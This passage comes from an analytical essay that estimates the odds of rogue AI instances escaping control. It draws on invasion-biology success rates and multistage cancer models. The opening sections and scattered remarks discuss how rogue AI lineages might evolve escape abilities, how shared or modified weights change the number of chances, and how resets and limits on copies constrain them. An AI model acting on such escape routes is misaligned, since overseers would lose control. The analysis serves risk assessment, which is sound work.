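How much resetting units helps depends on how they go rogue. If a single event is enough, and it is equally likely at any time, resetting doesn't help, because the total running time stays the same. But suppose a unit must pick up two separate faults, each with a small chance u per day. The chance of picking up both in a run of L days is roughly (uL)². A population that runs for NT unit-days completes NT/L runs, so the expected number of rogue units is about NTu²L. Resetting the units ten times as often therefore cuts that number to a tenth.

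### Where the argument can fail

If p is zero for every unit, no number of attempts will produce a success. The replication experiments and the incidents Krueger lists show that AI systems can pass some of the early steps, at least under favourable conditions, but not that any system could pass every step against determined defenders. Müller and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a lineage could evolve an ability it lacked at first. Developers could also supply the missing ability by releasing a more capable model, so p could rise above zero by next year even if it is zero today.

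The argument also fails if p, each unit's chance of success, falls fast enough as the number of units, N, grows. Selection for escape is the best reason to expect p to rise instead, but it only applies to rogue units that leave descendants. If a developer catches a rogue instance before it leaves any, the developer can learn from it, but no later instance inherits anything from it. Neither the argument about somebody's instance nor the one from cancer explains why defenders would learn too slowly in that case.

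Finally, a million copies of a model may count as only one unit because they share the same weights. Those who worry about a single rogue instance treat every copy going rogue at once as a separate danger, and don't ask how shared weights affect the number of chances. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's point about public weights comes closer to an answer, because people who modify a model produce many different versions of it.

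Running many different models can raise the chance of a success far more than running many copies of one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a flaw that would let at least one of its copies succeed if enough of them ran. The chance of a success from this flaw cannot exceed 10%, however many copies people run. With 30 models, each with an independent 10% chance of such a flaw, the chance of at least one success could reach 96%. Thirty versions of the same public model would add much less if they all inherited the same flaw.

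## How often introduced species become established and harmful

The values of p in these calculations were hypothetical. Invasion biologists have spent four decades trying to measure the actual rates for introduced species. For much of that time, many relied on the tens rule, under which about 1% of introduced species become invasive. Later estimates are roughly 6 to 25 times higher. Some of that gap may come from unrecorded failed introductions, so the true rates remain in dispute.

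### Where the tens rule came from

The rule goes back to the British ecologist Mark Williamson. He and Brown analysed invasions of Britain in 1986, and he and Fitter returned to the subject in 1996 with early databases of introduced plants and animals. He also published a book on invasions that year. Pfadenhauer and Bradley point out in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (2024) that the early figures came mostly from a few small sets of British and Australian plants.

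The full rule has three steps. About 10% of the species that people carry beyond their native range get into the wild through release or escape, about 10% of those form lasting populations, and about 10% of the established species become invasive or turn into pests. *What we know and don't know about invasive vertebrates in Europe* (Jeschke 2011) gives a shorter version, under the same name, that leaves out the first step. The success rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, depending on whether species that never get into the wild, such as plants kept in a greenhouse, count as attempts.

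Williamson's 1996 book allowed a range of 5% to 20% around the 10% figure at each step, based partly on the statistical uncertainty in the data. Over two steps, this gives an overall rate between 0.25% and 4%, a sixteenfold difference. Some groups fell outside the range for a single step. Williamson and Fitter estimated that about a third of insects released for biological control become established.

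Jeschke and Pyšek argue in *Tens rule* (a chapter of *Invasion Biology*, edited by Jeschke and Heger, 2018) that the 10% figure never had a proper basis and was "simply picked" because most introduced species seemed likely to fail. This is a little harsh, since Williamson and Fitter did have data that roughly fitted. But those data covered only a few groups in two countries, which gives no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere, and nobody had a model that explained why the rate should be 10% at every step.

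The rule spread anyway, to popular books and an exhibition at the botanic garden in Potsdam. In 1993 biologists used it for genetically modified organisms, an early case of applying a success rate from wild species to a new technology.

### Spreading and doing harm

Jeschke and Pyšek split the rule into two claims that most accounts treat as one. Under the *invasion tens rule*, about 10% of the species at each stage reach the next, from transport to introduction to establishment to spread. Under the *impact tens rule*, about 10% of established species, and so about 1% of introduced ones, do significant harm to nature, the economy or human health.

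Harm tends to grow as an invasion proceeds, but Jeschke and Pyšek don't count it as a stage because it can happen at any point. A species can spread across a continent and do little damage, while a parasite can do damage as soon as it arrives, before it becomes established. Likewise, an AI instance that wiped a hospital's records in its first minute would do harm without persisting or growing. Multiplying the chances of passing every step would therefore underestimate the chance of damage.

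### Tests of the rule

An early challenge came from *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005), which covered every freshwater fish, mammal and bird native to either continent. About half of the species introduced from one continent to the other established, and about half of those then spread, so an introduced vertebrate had about a 25% chance of becoming invasive. According to the Cary Institute's *Undesirable Expatriates*, Jeschke contrasted this with the 1% figure that dominated risk assessments at the time, which he said came from plants.

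Success rates did not clearly differ between the two directions. This counts against the old idea that Eurasian species are exceptionally good invaders and the idea that North America's richer, less disturbed ecosystems keep invaders out better.

The success rate falls from 25% to 1.25% if we count from all native vertebrates instead of only those introduced. People introduced only about 5% of the native vertebrates from one continent to the other, and 5% times 50% times 50% is 1.25%, which is close to the tens rule. But the 5% mostly reflects which animals people chose to ship, and is weak evidence of how hard it was for an animal to survive on the other continent.

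That choice probably raised the later rates too. Jeschke explained that the study concentrated on larger vertebrates because the historical records were better, and that people had often introduced these animals on purpose. Someone who wants a fur animal or game bird to thrive will pick a suitable species and place. Species that arrive by accident get no such help, so 50% per step may be too high for them.

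Other animals gave similar results. *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* used a United Nations database to follow 123 aquatic species introduced into six European countries. On average, 63% became established, more than three times the top of Williamson's range.

In *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012) collected records of 206 successful and 165 failed introductions of amphibians, and 560 successful and 641 failed introductions of reptiles. They report average success rates of 67% for amphibians and 62% for reptiles, but dividing all the successes by all the records gives only 56% and 47%. Averaging over species or places would explain the difference, because a place with two records would then count as much as a place with fifty.

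Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, gathered 74 tests of the tens rule. Of these, 50 covered establishment, 17 covered the step from establishment to spread or pest status, and seven covered the step from transport to release. They counted a test as supporting the rule if the rate was between 5% and 20%, as contradicting it if the rate was above 25%, and as undecided otherwise. Only 28% of the tests supported the rule.

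The scoring was lopsided, since a rate of 1% counted as undecided while 30% counted against the rule. Scoring low rates more strictly could only have added evidence against the rule, so it would not have raised the 28%. Support for the rule was stronger among plants and invertebrates than among vertebrates.

Jeschke and Pyšek's meta-analysis pooled the rates themselves from 102 tests in 65 publications and found no support for the tens rule. On average, about 25% of plants and invertebrates and about 50% of vertebrates got through each step, so they propose replacing it with a 25% rule and a 50% rule. They also found no support for the impact tens rule, but thought the evidence was too limited to justify a new number for harm.

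Pfadenhauer and Bradley have since provided much better evidence on how often established plants cause harm. Their database covers 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plant species, counting a plant as invasive if it has negative impacts. On average, 17% of the established plants in a country were invasive, compared with 25% on a continent. Among places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species, the share ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%.

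*Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from the Northeast Climate Adaptation Science Center, suggests a "twenties rule". The highest rates, up to 33%, were on tropical islands, and the lowest, 7.2%, were on some mainlands. The average in the northeastern United States and neighbouring Canadian provinces was 11.1%, so the tens rule still works there. Using the global average would overestimate the risk in Massachusetts, while using the tens rule would underestimate it in Hawaii.

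Part of the gap between countries and continents may arise because a plant established in several countries counts as invasive on the continent if it does harm in any of them. A plant with a 17% chance of doing harm in each of two countries has a 31% chance of doing harm in at least one, if the outcomes are independent.

The variation between places also suggests that the success rate depends on both the species and its surroundings. In the 2012 review, ideas about how invaders interact with their new surroundings had more support than the tens rule. For example, 54% of tests supported the idea that species succeed abroad because they have left their enemies behind.

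Another of these ideas, *invasional meltdown*, is that each invader makes it easier for the next to survive or do damage. It had the most support, with 77% of 30 tests supporting it, although support was 41 percentage points lower in the later tests than in the earlier ones. If the idea is right, introductions are not independent, and early failures are weaker evidence about later chances than the simple formula implies.

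### Failures that nobody recorded

Many failed introductions are never recorded, which weakens all these rates. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff argue in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (2012) that the studies contradicting the tens rule are inadequate for this reason. They compared data on birds in Hawaii and Britain with the data in an earlier study, and found that missing failures, together with a tendency to report invaders more often than harmless species, had made both establishment and invasion look more common than they were. Williamson had an obvious interest in defending the rule, but the problem is real.

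How much difference it makes depends on how many failures are missing. Suppose that the true success rate is p, that every success gets into the records, and that only a fraction v of the failures do. Then

apparent success rate = p / (p + (1 − p)v).

If the true rate is 10%, the records will show the following:

| Share of failures on record | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| 1 in 3 | 25% |
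| 1 in 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% |

So the tens rule could still be right about how often plants and invertebrates become established if people missed two-thirds of the failures. That is easy to believe of species that arrive by accident. For vertebrates, people would have to have missed eight out of nine failures. That is harder to believe of animals that someone paid to ship across the Atlantic, though people could more easily have missed the failures of escaped pets.

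The objection is also weaker at the next step, from establishment to spread. An established mammal population that stays in one valley is fairly easy to find, so missing records probably don't explain why half of the established vertebrates went on to spread. If all the missing failures were at the establishment step, lowering the vertebrate rate from 25% to 1% would require 2,400 unrecorded introductions for every 100 on record.

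Ferreira and colleagues' results partly fit the objection. They found lower establishment rates in Europe and North America, where the data are presumably better, than in the world as a whole, but even those rates were above 10%.

Time lags create a bias in the opposite direction. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, describes introduced species that remain inconspicuous for decades before their numbers rise sharply. One reason is that a very small population is still very small after it doubles, so early growth is easy to miss. Small populations may also struggle to find mates or need time to adapt to the new place. Some species counted as harmless today will therefore cause harm later. Unrecorded failures make establishment look too likely, while time lags make spread and harm look too rare. Nobody knows how closely the two errors cancel out.

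### Where failures leave a record

Watching a place closely enough can reveal the failures that other records miss. Environmental staff in eastern Spain did this at 53 coastal wetlands from 1984 to 2023, visiting almost daily during each breeding season to count nesting waterbirds. Pollution, drainage and hunting had nearly emptied the wetlands. Once the authorities protected them, native birds began to return, and the staff recorded 47 breeding species.

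Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, used these counts to study what happened after each arrival. About 20% of colonisations lasted. In 538 of the 640 combinations of a species and a wetland, the total number of breeding birds over the 40 years was modest at most. In these cases the birds typically nested for a few years, 4.3 on average, and then disappeared. Some species came back and failed again several times.

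Success was also often temporary. In the 102 combinations where a species became abundant, 77% of the populations went through at least one boom and bust, and only 15% rose steadily. Anyone surveying these populations during a boom would have classified many of them as secure.

These were native birds with healthy populations nearby, so the 20% isn't an estimate for foreign species. It may also be too high as a rate for all arrivals, because the counts leave out pairs that landed and left without nesting. And it is the rate for one species in one wetland. A species could fail in most of the 53 wetlands and still establish itself in the region, so 20% per wetland is compatible with 50% per country.

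Biological control also has records of failed introductions, because the people who release insects or fungi against a weed need official approval and want to know whether the release worked. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* reports 1,120 releases of 365 species against 133 weeds in 75 countries in the twentieth century. Researchers choose these species carefully, rear them and release them where their food plant is abundant. Biological control insects in general get similar help, so if Williamson and Fitter were right that only about a third of them establish, most insects that arrive by accident probably do worse.

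Harm from weed control agents has been rarer still. Of 512 agents released by May 2012, four, or 0.8%, are known to have reduced populations of non-target plants. Another 39 fed on non-target plants without lasting effects on the plants' numbers. All four harmful species attacked cacti or thistles closely related to their targets. Some damage may have gone unnoticed, but a collapsing plant population is hard to miss. The 0.8% rate is far below the 17% to 25% for established plants.

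The comparison is inexact because the 512 include agents that never became established. Still, careful selection probably explains much of the difference, since researchers look for species that eat the weed and little else. This somewhat supports Boudry's argument that breeders can keep AI systems docile.

Screening a species before release can fail to prevent harm. Before releasing a weevil to control thistles in North America in 1969, researchers tested whether it would damage crops, and it passed. It then attacked native thistles, which few people had thought worth protecting. The weevil's diet made this predictable, but the people who approved the release were concerned mainly with farming.

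### Species, releases and individuals

The same introductions can give different success rates depending on whether success is counted per species, per release or per individual. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a global data set of 1,466 bird introductions, of which 744 failed, so the success rate per release was 49%.

Suppose each release consists of 20 birds and people release each species in three places. If each release has an independent 49% chance of success, a species has an 87% chance of establishing in at least one place. If each bird has its own independent chance of founding a population, that chance must be 3.3% for a group of 20 to succeed 49% of the time. The same record therefore supports a rate of 87% per species, 49% per release or 3.3% per bird.

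The per-bird rate should be applied only to the number of birds, and the per-release rate only to the number of releases. A 95% chance of at least one established population takes 89 birds or five releases. These are similar amounts, because five releases of 20 birds each total 100 birds. Applying the 3.3% per-bird rate to releases would give the wrong answer of 89 releases.

The rate per individual may not make sense on its own, because animals need mates. In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and their descendants invaded the rest of Europe in less than three decades, but a single male could not have reproduced.

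Most published rates are per species. The nearest AI equivalent of a species is probably a model, since its copies share weights much as members of a species share most of their genes. A release of organisms is more like one company's deployment of that model, and an individual organism is like a running instance. Multiplying a species rate of 1% or 25% by 100 million instances would therefore be a mistake, even if AI systems behaved exactly like invasive species.

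### How many introductions it takes

How many species must be introduced to produce one invader depends heavily on who is right in the dispute over the tens rule. The table assumes that a species must establish and then spread, that its chance of success is the same at both steps, and that each species' outcome is independent of the others'.

| Chance at each step | Chance of passing both | Introductions for a 95% chance of at least one invader | Invaders expected from 1,000 introductions |
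|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (bottom of Williamson's range) | 0.25% | 1,197 | 2.5 |
| 10% (tens rule) | 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 20% (top of Williamson's range) | 4% | 74 | 40 |
| 25% (plants and invertebrates) | 6.25% | 47 | 62.5 |
| 50% (vertebrates) | 25% | 11 | 250 |

If a country admitted 50 new vertebrate species, the tens rule implies about a 39% chance that at least one would become invasive. Under the 50% rule, at least one invader is practically certain and about a dozen are expected. Jeschke notes that governments need such a rate to decide whether border controls are worth their cost. If the true chance is 25%, keeping out 100 species prevents about 25 invasions instead of the one predicted by the tens rule, so a government that relied on that rule could easily reject controls that were worth their cost.

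With enough introductions, at least one invader is likely whichever estimate of the rate is correct. Even at the lowest rate in the table, 1,000 introductions give a 92% chance of at least one, so the rate mainly affects how many invaders there will be. In the AI debate, the plausible values of p differ so much that whether any success is likely still depends on which value is correct.

### The worldwide count

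The largest official count comes from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments. In its 2023 assessment, IPBES reported more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide and more than 3,500 invasive ones, meaning those with documented harmful effects.

That is about 9.5% of the established species, almost exactly what the impact tens rule predicts. But the share was 6% for plants, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates, so the match is partly a coincidence that depends on the mix of species counted. A species also counts as invasive only if its effects have been documented, so unstudied species are counted as harmless.

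Pfadenhauer and Bradley's newer database shows how much the count of invasive species depends on the definition of "invasive" and on the search. It contains 2,924 invasive plants, nearly three times the 1,061 in the IPBES assessment. It also lists 9,501 established plants, and the centre's total of more than 12,000 species suggests that these do not include the invasive ones. If so, about 24% of the plants are invasive, four times the IPBES share.

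According to Simberloff (2024), researchers once believed that very few non-native species cause problems, but came to think that substantial numbers do as research accumulated. Some of that change may have occurred because researchers have more reason to study species that are already causing trouble.

The number of introductions is still growing. IPBES estimated that people introduce about 200 new alien species a year. *Biological invasions: a global assessment* reports that new records of alien birds and invertebrates in Europe and Central Asia have risen sharply in recent decades, and that the pet trade will probably bring in more species. The number of harmful species would keep rising even if all introductions stopped now. Some species that people have already introduced have not yet begun to spread, a backlog Pearson calls an *invasion debt*.

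## Why cancer is rare per cell and common per person

A single cell can start a cancer, so we can calculate a success rate per cell, whereas most invasion records don't give a rate per individual organism. About one in 60 trillion cells starts a cancer, yet roughly 40% of people get cancer.

### The two ends of the scale

The National Cancer Institute's *SEER Stat Fact Sheets* put an American's lifetime chance of a cancer diagnosis at 40.35%, based on rates from 2003 to 2005. The figure has changed little since then. Fox News reports a lifetime risk of almost 40%, citing USAFacts, a nonprofit that compiles government data.

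*Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells* reports that earlier estimates of the number of cells in a human body ranged from 1 trillion to 100 trillion. Newer estimates are much closer together. *Cell Type Populations for 3D Anatomical Structures of the Human Reference Atlas* gives 27 to 37 trillion, and *All That Glitters Ain't Gold*, a review of research on gut bacteria, gives about 30 trillion.

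With N at 30 trillion, we can run the formula for at least one success backwards. If 1 − (1 − p)^N = 0.4, then

p = 1 − 0.6^(1/N) ≈ 0.51 / (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^−14.

That is one chance in 59 trillion. Assuming 27 or 37 trillion cells instead changes p only slightly, to 1.9 × 10^−14 or 1.4 × 10^−14.

Cells also die and divide, so a person has far more than 30 trillion of them over a lifetime. A common textbook estimate is 10^16 cell divisions, which gives a chance of cancer of about 5 × 10^−17 per division. As with the bird introductions, each rate should be multiplied only by the count used to calculate it.

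Both rates are averages, and few cells have close to the average chance of starting a cancer. Most of the body's cells are red blood cells, which have no nucleus and so no nuclear DNA to mutate. Most other cells don't live long enough to collect many mutations. The lining of the colon, for example, contains about 15 million tiny pits called *crypts*. Each crypt has about 2,000 cells, but only a few are *stem cells*, the long-lived cells that divide to replace the rest. If a crypt has eight stem cells, the other 99.6% of its cells are very unlikely to start a cancer.

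Calabrese and Shibata (2010) estimate in *A simple algebraic cancer equation* that about five of every 1.5 billion crypt lineages turn cancerous over 100 years. That is about three in a billion, nearly 200,000 times the average for all the body's cells, so the average badly understates the danger from this small group of cells.

### Several changes in one cell

A cell's chance also depends heavily on its age. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, began with two earlier analyses of death statistics, one of stomach cancer in American women and one of all cancers in men from four countries. Both had found that between ages 25 and 74, the death rate rose with about the sixth power of age, so doubling a person's age multiplied the death rate by about 64.

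A single random event could not easily produce this pattern. If one event were enough to cause cancer and it was equally likely in any year, 70-year-olds would get cancer at about the same rate as 35-year-olds. But suppose a cell needs k separate events, each with a small chance a per year. By age t, a cell has had any particular event with probability of about at, and all k of them with probability (at)^k. Among N cells, the expected number with all k is N(at)^k. New cancers appear at the rate at which this number grows, which is

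kNa^k × t^(k−1).

A death rate that rises with the sixth power of age therefore suggests seven events. If the events must happen in a fixed order, the rate is lower but rises with the same power of age. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the formula for that case.

Weiss (2004) reports in *Multistage carcinogenesis* that Armitage and Doll inferred six or seven events but were careful not to call them mutations. Biologists now think most of them are. They call a genetic change that helps a cell lineage outgrow its neighbours a *driver mutation*. A cell needs several of these separate events to become cancerous, and their probabilities multiply, so the chance that any one cell does so is tiny.

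However, the age pattern doesn't prove that cancer requires six or seven events. Three years later, Armitage and Doll themselves proposed a theory with only two stages in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution*. Risk can also rise steeply if a partly changed cell multiplies, because the number of cells that need only one more change then grows with age.

### The colon, worked through

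Calabrese and Shibata turned the multistage idea into an equation simple enough for a spreadsheet. A person's chance of colorectal cancer is

1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − u)^d)^k)^(Nm).

Here u is the chance that a particular kind of driver mutation occurs in one cell division, d is the number of times a stem cell lineage has divided since birth, and k is the number of different driver mutations a cell needs. N is now the number of stem cells per crypt rather than the whole population, and m is the number of crypts, so Nm is the number of stem cells at risk.

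The main version of the calculation uses k = 6, N = 8 and m = 15 million, with one division every four days. It sets u at 3 in a million, based on a mutation rate of about one per billion DNA bases per division, a typical gene length of about 1,000 bases, and the assumption that a mutation in any of three genes would be enough.

By age 80, a lineage has divided about 7,300 times, and the calculation goes like this:

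- the chance that a lineage has one particular driver mutation is 1 − (1 − u)^d, or about 2.2%;
- the chance that it has all six is 0.022^6, or about 1 in 10 billion;
- with 120 million stem cells, the chance that at least one has all six is about 1.2%.

The last step is the formula for the probability of at least one success, and the earlier steps show where p comes from and why it grows with time. If all six mutations had to occur in the same division, the chance would be less than 10^−33 and nobody would get cancer this way. Cancer is possible because a cell lineage keeps its mutations, so the six can accumulate over many divisions.

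The result changes enormously if a cell needs one mutation more or fewer:

| Mutations needed | Cancer by age 40 | By age 60 | By age 80 | By age 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 13% | 44% | 82% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 0.0002% | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

People with *familial adenomatous polyposis* (FAP) are born with one of the mutations already in every cell. They inherit a damaged copy of a gene called APC, which is also mutated in most other colorectal cancers. Calabrese and Shibata model FAP by lowering k from 6 to 5, which raises the risk of colorectal cancer by age 80 from 1.2% to 44%. They also double the number of stem cells per crypt, because lineages with the damaged gene seem to last longer, which raises the risk to 68%.

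The effect of requiring one more mutation depends on the model. In Calabrese and Shibata's equation, each additional required mutation makes a lineage about 46 times less likely to become cancerous by age 80. In *Mathematical models of tissue stem and transit target cell divisions*, the chance of colorectal cancer is 60% if a cell needs two mutations, about 1 in 18,000 if it needs three and about 1 in 300 million if it needs four.

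Some inputs to the equation affect the risk much more than others. If the colon had 10% more stem cells, the risk would rise by about 10%. But if cells mutated or divided 10% faster, it would rise by about 77%, because the increase applies to all six mutations and 1.1^6 is about 1.77. Calabrese and Shibata suggest that a change this small could explain the higher cancer risk of people with inflammatory bowel disease.

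These inputs could be wrong even though the result fits the cancer statistics. Calabrese and Shibata chose the number of mutations and of stem cells partly to match those statistics, and they call the equation a teaching tool. They obtained a similar curve with five mutations, 40 stem cells per crypt and a mutation chance of one in a million. That version also gives a risk of about 1.2% by age 80. We can't work out how many steps there are or how hard each one is from cancer rates alone, even with excellent data.

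### How much is luck

Tissues differ greatly in how many stem cells they have and how often those cells divide, so their cancer risks should differ too. In a much-disputed 2015 analysis of 31 types of cancer, Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein found a correlation of about 0.8 between a tissue's lifetime number of stem cell divisions and its lifetime cancer risk in the United States. Squaring the correlation gives 0.65, so differences in the number of divisions could account for about two-thirds of the variation in risk between tissues. *Lack of Correlation between Stem-Cell Proliferation and Radiation- or Smoking-Associated Cancer Risk* gives a 95% interval of 40% to 81% for this share.

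In people with familial adenomatous polyposis (FAP), for example, all cells carry the same inherited mutation, but colorectal cancer is about 30 times as likely as cancer of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The colon has about 150 times as many stem cell divisions as the duodenum.

The correlation doesn't show that two-thirds of cancers are bad luck, though the finding became famous as that claim, and *A research note regarding "Variation in cancer risk among tissues"* (Tarabichi, Detours and colleagues, 2016) describes it that way. If a pollutant doubled the risk of cancer in every tissue, the correlation would not change, even though the pollutant would cause half of all cancers.

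Tarabichi and colleagues give a real case of the same problem, in which an analysis based on average American rates misses that vaccination can prevent many liver cancers because it doesn't separate out high-risk groups. In *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argue that most cancer risk comes from factors other than random copying errors. *Ancient oncogenesis, infection and human evolution* draws on Wu's work to put the environment's share at 70% to 90%.

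In *Musings on the theory that variation in cancer risk among tissues*, Tomasetti and Vogelstein (2015) answered their critics with a thought experiment in which an industrial chemical, "Agent R", stands for cell division. About three mutations occur each time a normal cell divides. Suppose an epidemiologist found Agent R in everybody's tissues, at concentrations that correlated 0.8 with cancer risk. The epidemiologist would conclude that Agent R was probably responsible for most of the variation in risk between tissues.

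This is a good defence of the claim that cell division helps explain why some tissues get more cancer than others, but it is little help in estimating how many cancers people could prevent. Both sides can be right, because one cancer can have several causes. Suppose that some exposure raises the mutation rate in the six-mutation model by 10%. Copying errors would still cause 91% of all mutations, but without the exposure, 44% of the cancers would not have happened by that age.

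*A Simple 3-Parameter Model for Cancer Incidences* raises a different objection. As stem cell divisions add up with age, cancer risk within one tissue rises much more steeply than it does with the number of divisions from one tissue to another. If the total number of divisions determined risk, the two increases would match. The multistage model predicts this difference. Doubling either the number of stem cells or the number of times each one divides doubles the total number of divisions. If cancer requires six mutations, however, doubling the number of cells doubles the risk, while doubling the divisions per cell multiplies it by almost 64. The total is therefore a crude measure of risk, because it can be the same for many short lineages as for a few long ones, which are more dangerous.

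*Lack of Correlation* found no link between how much a tissue's stem cells divide and its risk of cancer from radiation or smoking. This is evidence against Tomasetti and Vogelstein's view that cell division is essential even in cancers with a strong external cause.

### Partway to cancer in healthy tissue

If cancer takes several steps, healthy people should have many cells that have completed some of them. Researchers could not test this well until they could detect mutations present in only a small fraction of the cells in a sample.

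Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues took 234 small samples from normal eyelid skin that surgeons had removed from four people aged 55 to 73, and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each sample (*High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, 2015). Between 18% and 32% of the cells carried a driver mutation, and a square centimetre contained about 140 such mutations. The researchers inferred which genes contained drivers by comparing mutations that change a protein with mutations that don't. An excess of the first kind suggests that those mutations helped cells multiply.

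Normal cells had an average of 0.27 driver mutations each, compared with 2.7 in a typical squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. If drivers were scattered at random, about 1 cell in 370 would have three or more. That would be an enormous number of cells, yet very few of them become cancers. Martincorena and colleagues found groups of cells with two or three drivers that had not turned malignant. Having that many drivers therefore isn't sufficient to make a cell cancerous, and it probably needs a particular combination.

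Sunlight damages eyelids throughout life, so skin might have been unusual. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, examined 844 samples of oesophagus from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75, none of whom had a known history of oesophageal disease. The cells had about a tenth as many mutations as skin cells from people of similar age, but more of the tissue carried drivers. In middle-aged and older donors, 12% to 80% of cells had mutations in a gene called NOTCH1, and 2% to 37% had mutations in TP53. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* reports that clones with an advantage cover less than 10% of the oesophagus in people in their twenties but can cover up to 80% after the age of 60. (A *clone* here means a group of cells descended from one ancestor.)

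We can roughly estimate how often a lineage that has already passed one step becomes a cancer. The researchers estimated that the 17 square centimetres they sequenced held 3,915 driver mutations. If the whole lining of the oesophagus measures about 150 square centimetres, it holds around 35,000 of them. About one American in 200 gets oesophageal cancer, so about one driver mutation in 7 million leads to a cancer.

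*Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, analyzed cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers. The researchers used a sequencing method that makes fewer than five errors per billion DNA bases, so they could trust a mutation seen in a single molecule. They found about 62,000 driver mutations. In older people, 10% to 20% of the cells carried at least one.

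Comparing healthy tissue with cancers from similar tissue suggests that some driver mutations make cancer much more likely and others do not:

| Tissue and gene | Normal cells with a mutation | Cancers with a mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, NOTCH1 | 14% to 21% | 60% |
| Oesophagus, NOTCH1 | 25% to 42% | about 10% |
| Oesophagus, TP53 | 5% to 10% | over 90% |
| Mouth, NOTCH1 | about 10% | 16% |
| Mouth, TP53 | about 3% | 69% |

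The oesophagus figures are averages across all nine donors, and the figures for normal mouth cells come from people aged 65 to 85. The last two rows also include other head and neck cancers.

If these cancers had their TP53 mutations from the start, an oesophageal cell with such a mutation would be about 100 times as likely to produce a cancer as one without. The true ratio is probably lower, since some cancers may acquire the mutation later. NOTCH1 mutations seem to make an oesophageal cell less likely to produce a cancer. They help a clone spread, but they are less common in cancers than in the surrounding tissue. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (Abby, Dentro and colleagues, 2023) reported that these mutations impair tumour growth.

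Similarly, some of the largest clones in the skin samples had mutations in the gene FGFR3, which are common in harmless growths that never become malignant. Conversely, about 31% of squamous cell carcinomas have a potentially harmful mutation in the gene CDKN2A, but the researchers found only three mutations of any kind in that gene among all 234 samples. Mutations in CDKN2A seem to help a lineage only at a later stage. Martincorena (2019) writes in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* that some mutations may push cells "down evolutionary paths away from cancer". Invasion biologists likewise distinguish how widely a species spreads from how much harm it does.

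The large clones in skin may not have had an advantage. Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, simulated the outer layer of the skin and found that many large clones could just be old ones that had had more time to grow. If so, some of the lineages that look partway to cancer grew large only by chance. This explanation is weaker for the oesophagus, where mutations that disable NOTCH1 are more than 50 times as common as they would be without any advantage.

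### How partial success enlarges the pool

In Calabrese and Shibata's equation, a cell gains no benefit from having only some of the mutations it needs to become cancerous. In real tissue, a driver mutation often makes its cell multiply, and each descendant can then acquire the next mutation.

By their figures, a colon stem cell acquires a given driver mutation about once every 3,650 years. A single cell with five of the six mutations would almost certainly never get the last one, but a clone of 1,000 such cells would get it in less than four years on average.

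The effect multiplies over several steps. Suppose a tissue has 100 million cells, a cancer needs three mutations, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per cell per year. Over 50 years, the chance of a cancer is about 1 in 80,000. Now suppose that a cell quickly grows into a clone of 1,000 cells after its first mutation, and that a cell with two mutations does the same. The expected number of cancers rises a millionfold, to about 12, so at least one is nearly certain.

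This probably explains why the equation underestimates the risk for people with FAP. Even with five mutations and twice as many stem cells, it gives a risk of only about 4% by age 40, but people with untreated FAP usually develop colorectal cancer at around that age. They first grow hundreds of polyps, which are large clones of partly changed cells, and the equation leaves polyps out.

In the simple formula for the chance of at least one success, every unit has the same probability p throughout. Cancer is closer to a series of such formulas, in which success at one step determines how many cells can undergo the next. The number of cells in the body matters at the start, but the size of the clones matters increasingly at later steps.

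The body can also defend itself without killing every altered cell. In skin, clones with no apparent advantage covered an average of 0.15 square millimetres. Clones with TP53 mutations averaged 0.33 square millimetres, which is surprisingly small for cells that should keep outgrowing their neighbours. Martincorena and colleagues concluded that the rapid growth of such clones must end early, perhaps because surrounding cells hold them in.

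Lawson and colleagues found further evidence of this in the mouth. The share of cells with driver mutations rose roughly linearly with age as new small clones kept appearing, while the largest clones grew slowly or stopped growing. In blood, where no solid tissue confines the cells, both the share of mutant cells and the size of the largest clones rose almost exponentially. The researchers think the small size of clones in tissues like the mouth must be a major barrier to cancer.

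Size limits could work against rogue AI for the same reason. If a rogue AI instance could start only ten copies instead of 1,000, it would have a hundredth as many chances at the next step, even if nobody ever found it.

Many lineages also die out before they acquire a second mutation. In each crypt of the colon, the descendants of a single stem cell replace all the others about once every eight years. If each of the crypt's eight stem cells is equally likely to take over, a new mutation with no effect on survival has a seven in eight chance of vanishing. This resembles the early extinction of most lines in a branching process. Damage to the APC gene may help protect a lineage from dying out this way. In people with FAP, who inherit a damaged copy of the gene, a complete takeover takes about 30 years, so a lineage has more time to acquire another mutation. That may be one reason APC mutations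 are so common in colorectal cancer.

### After a tumour forms

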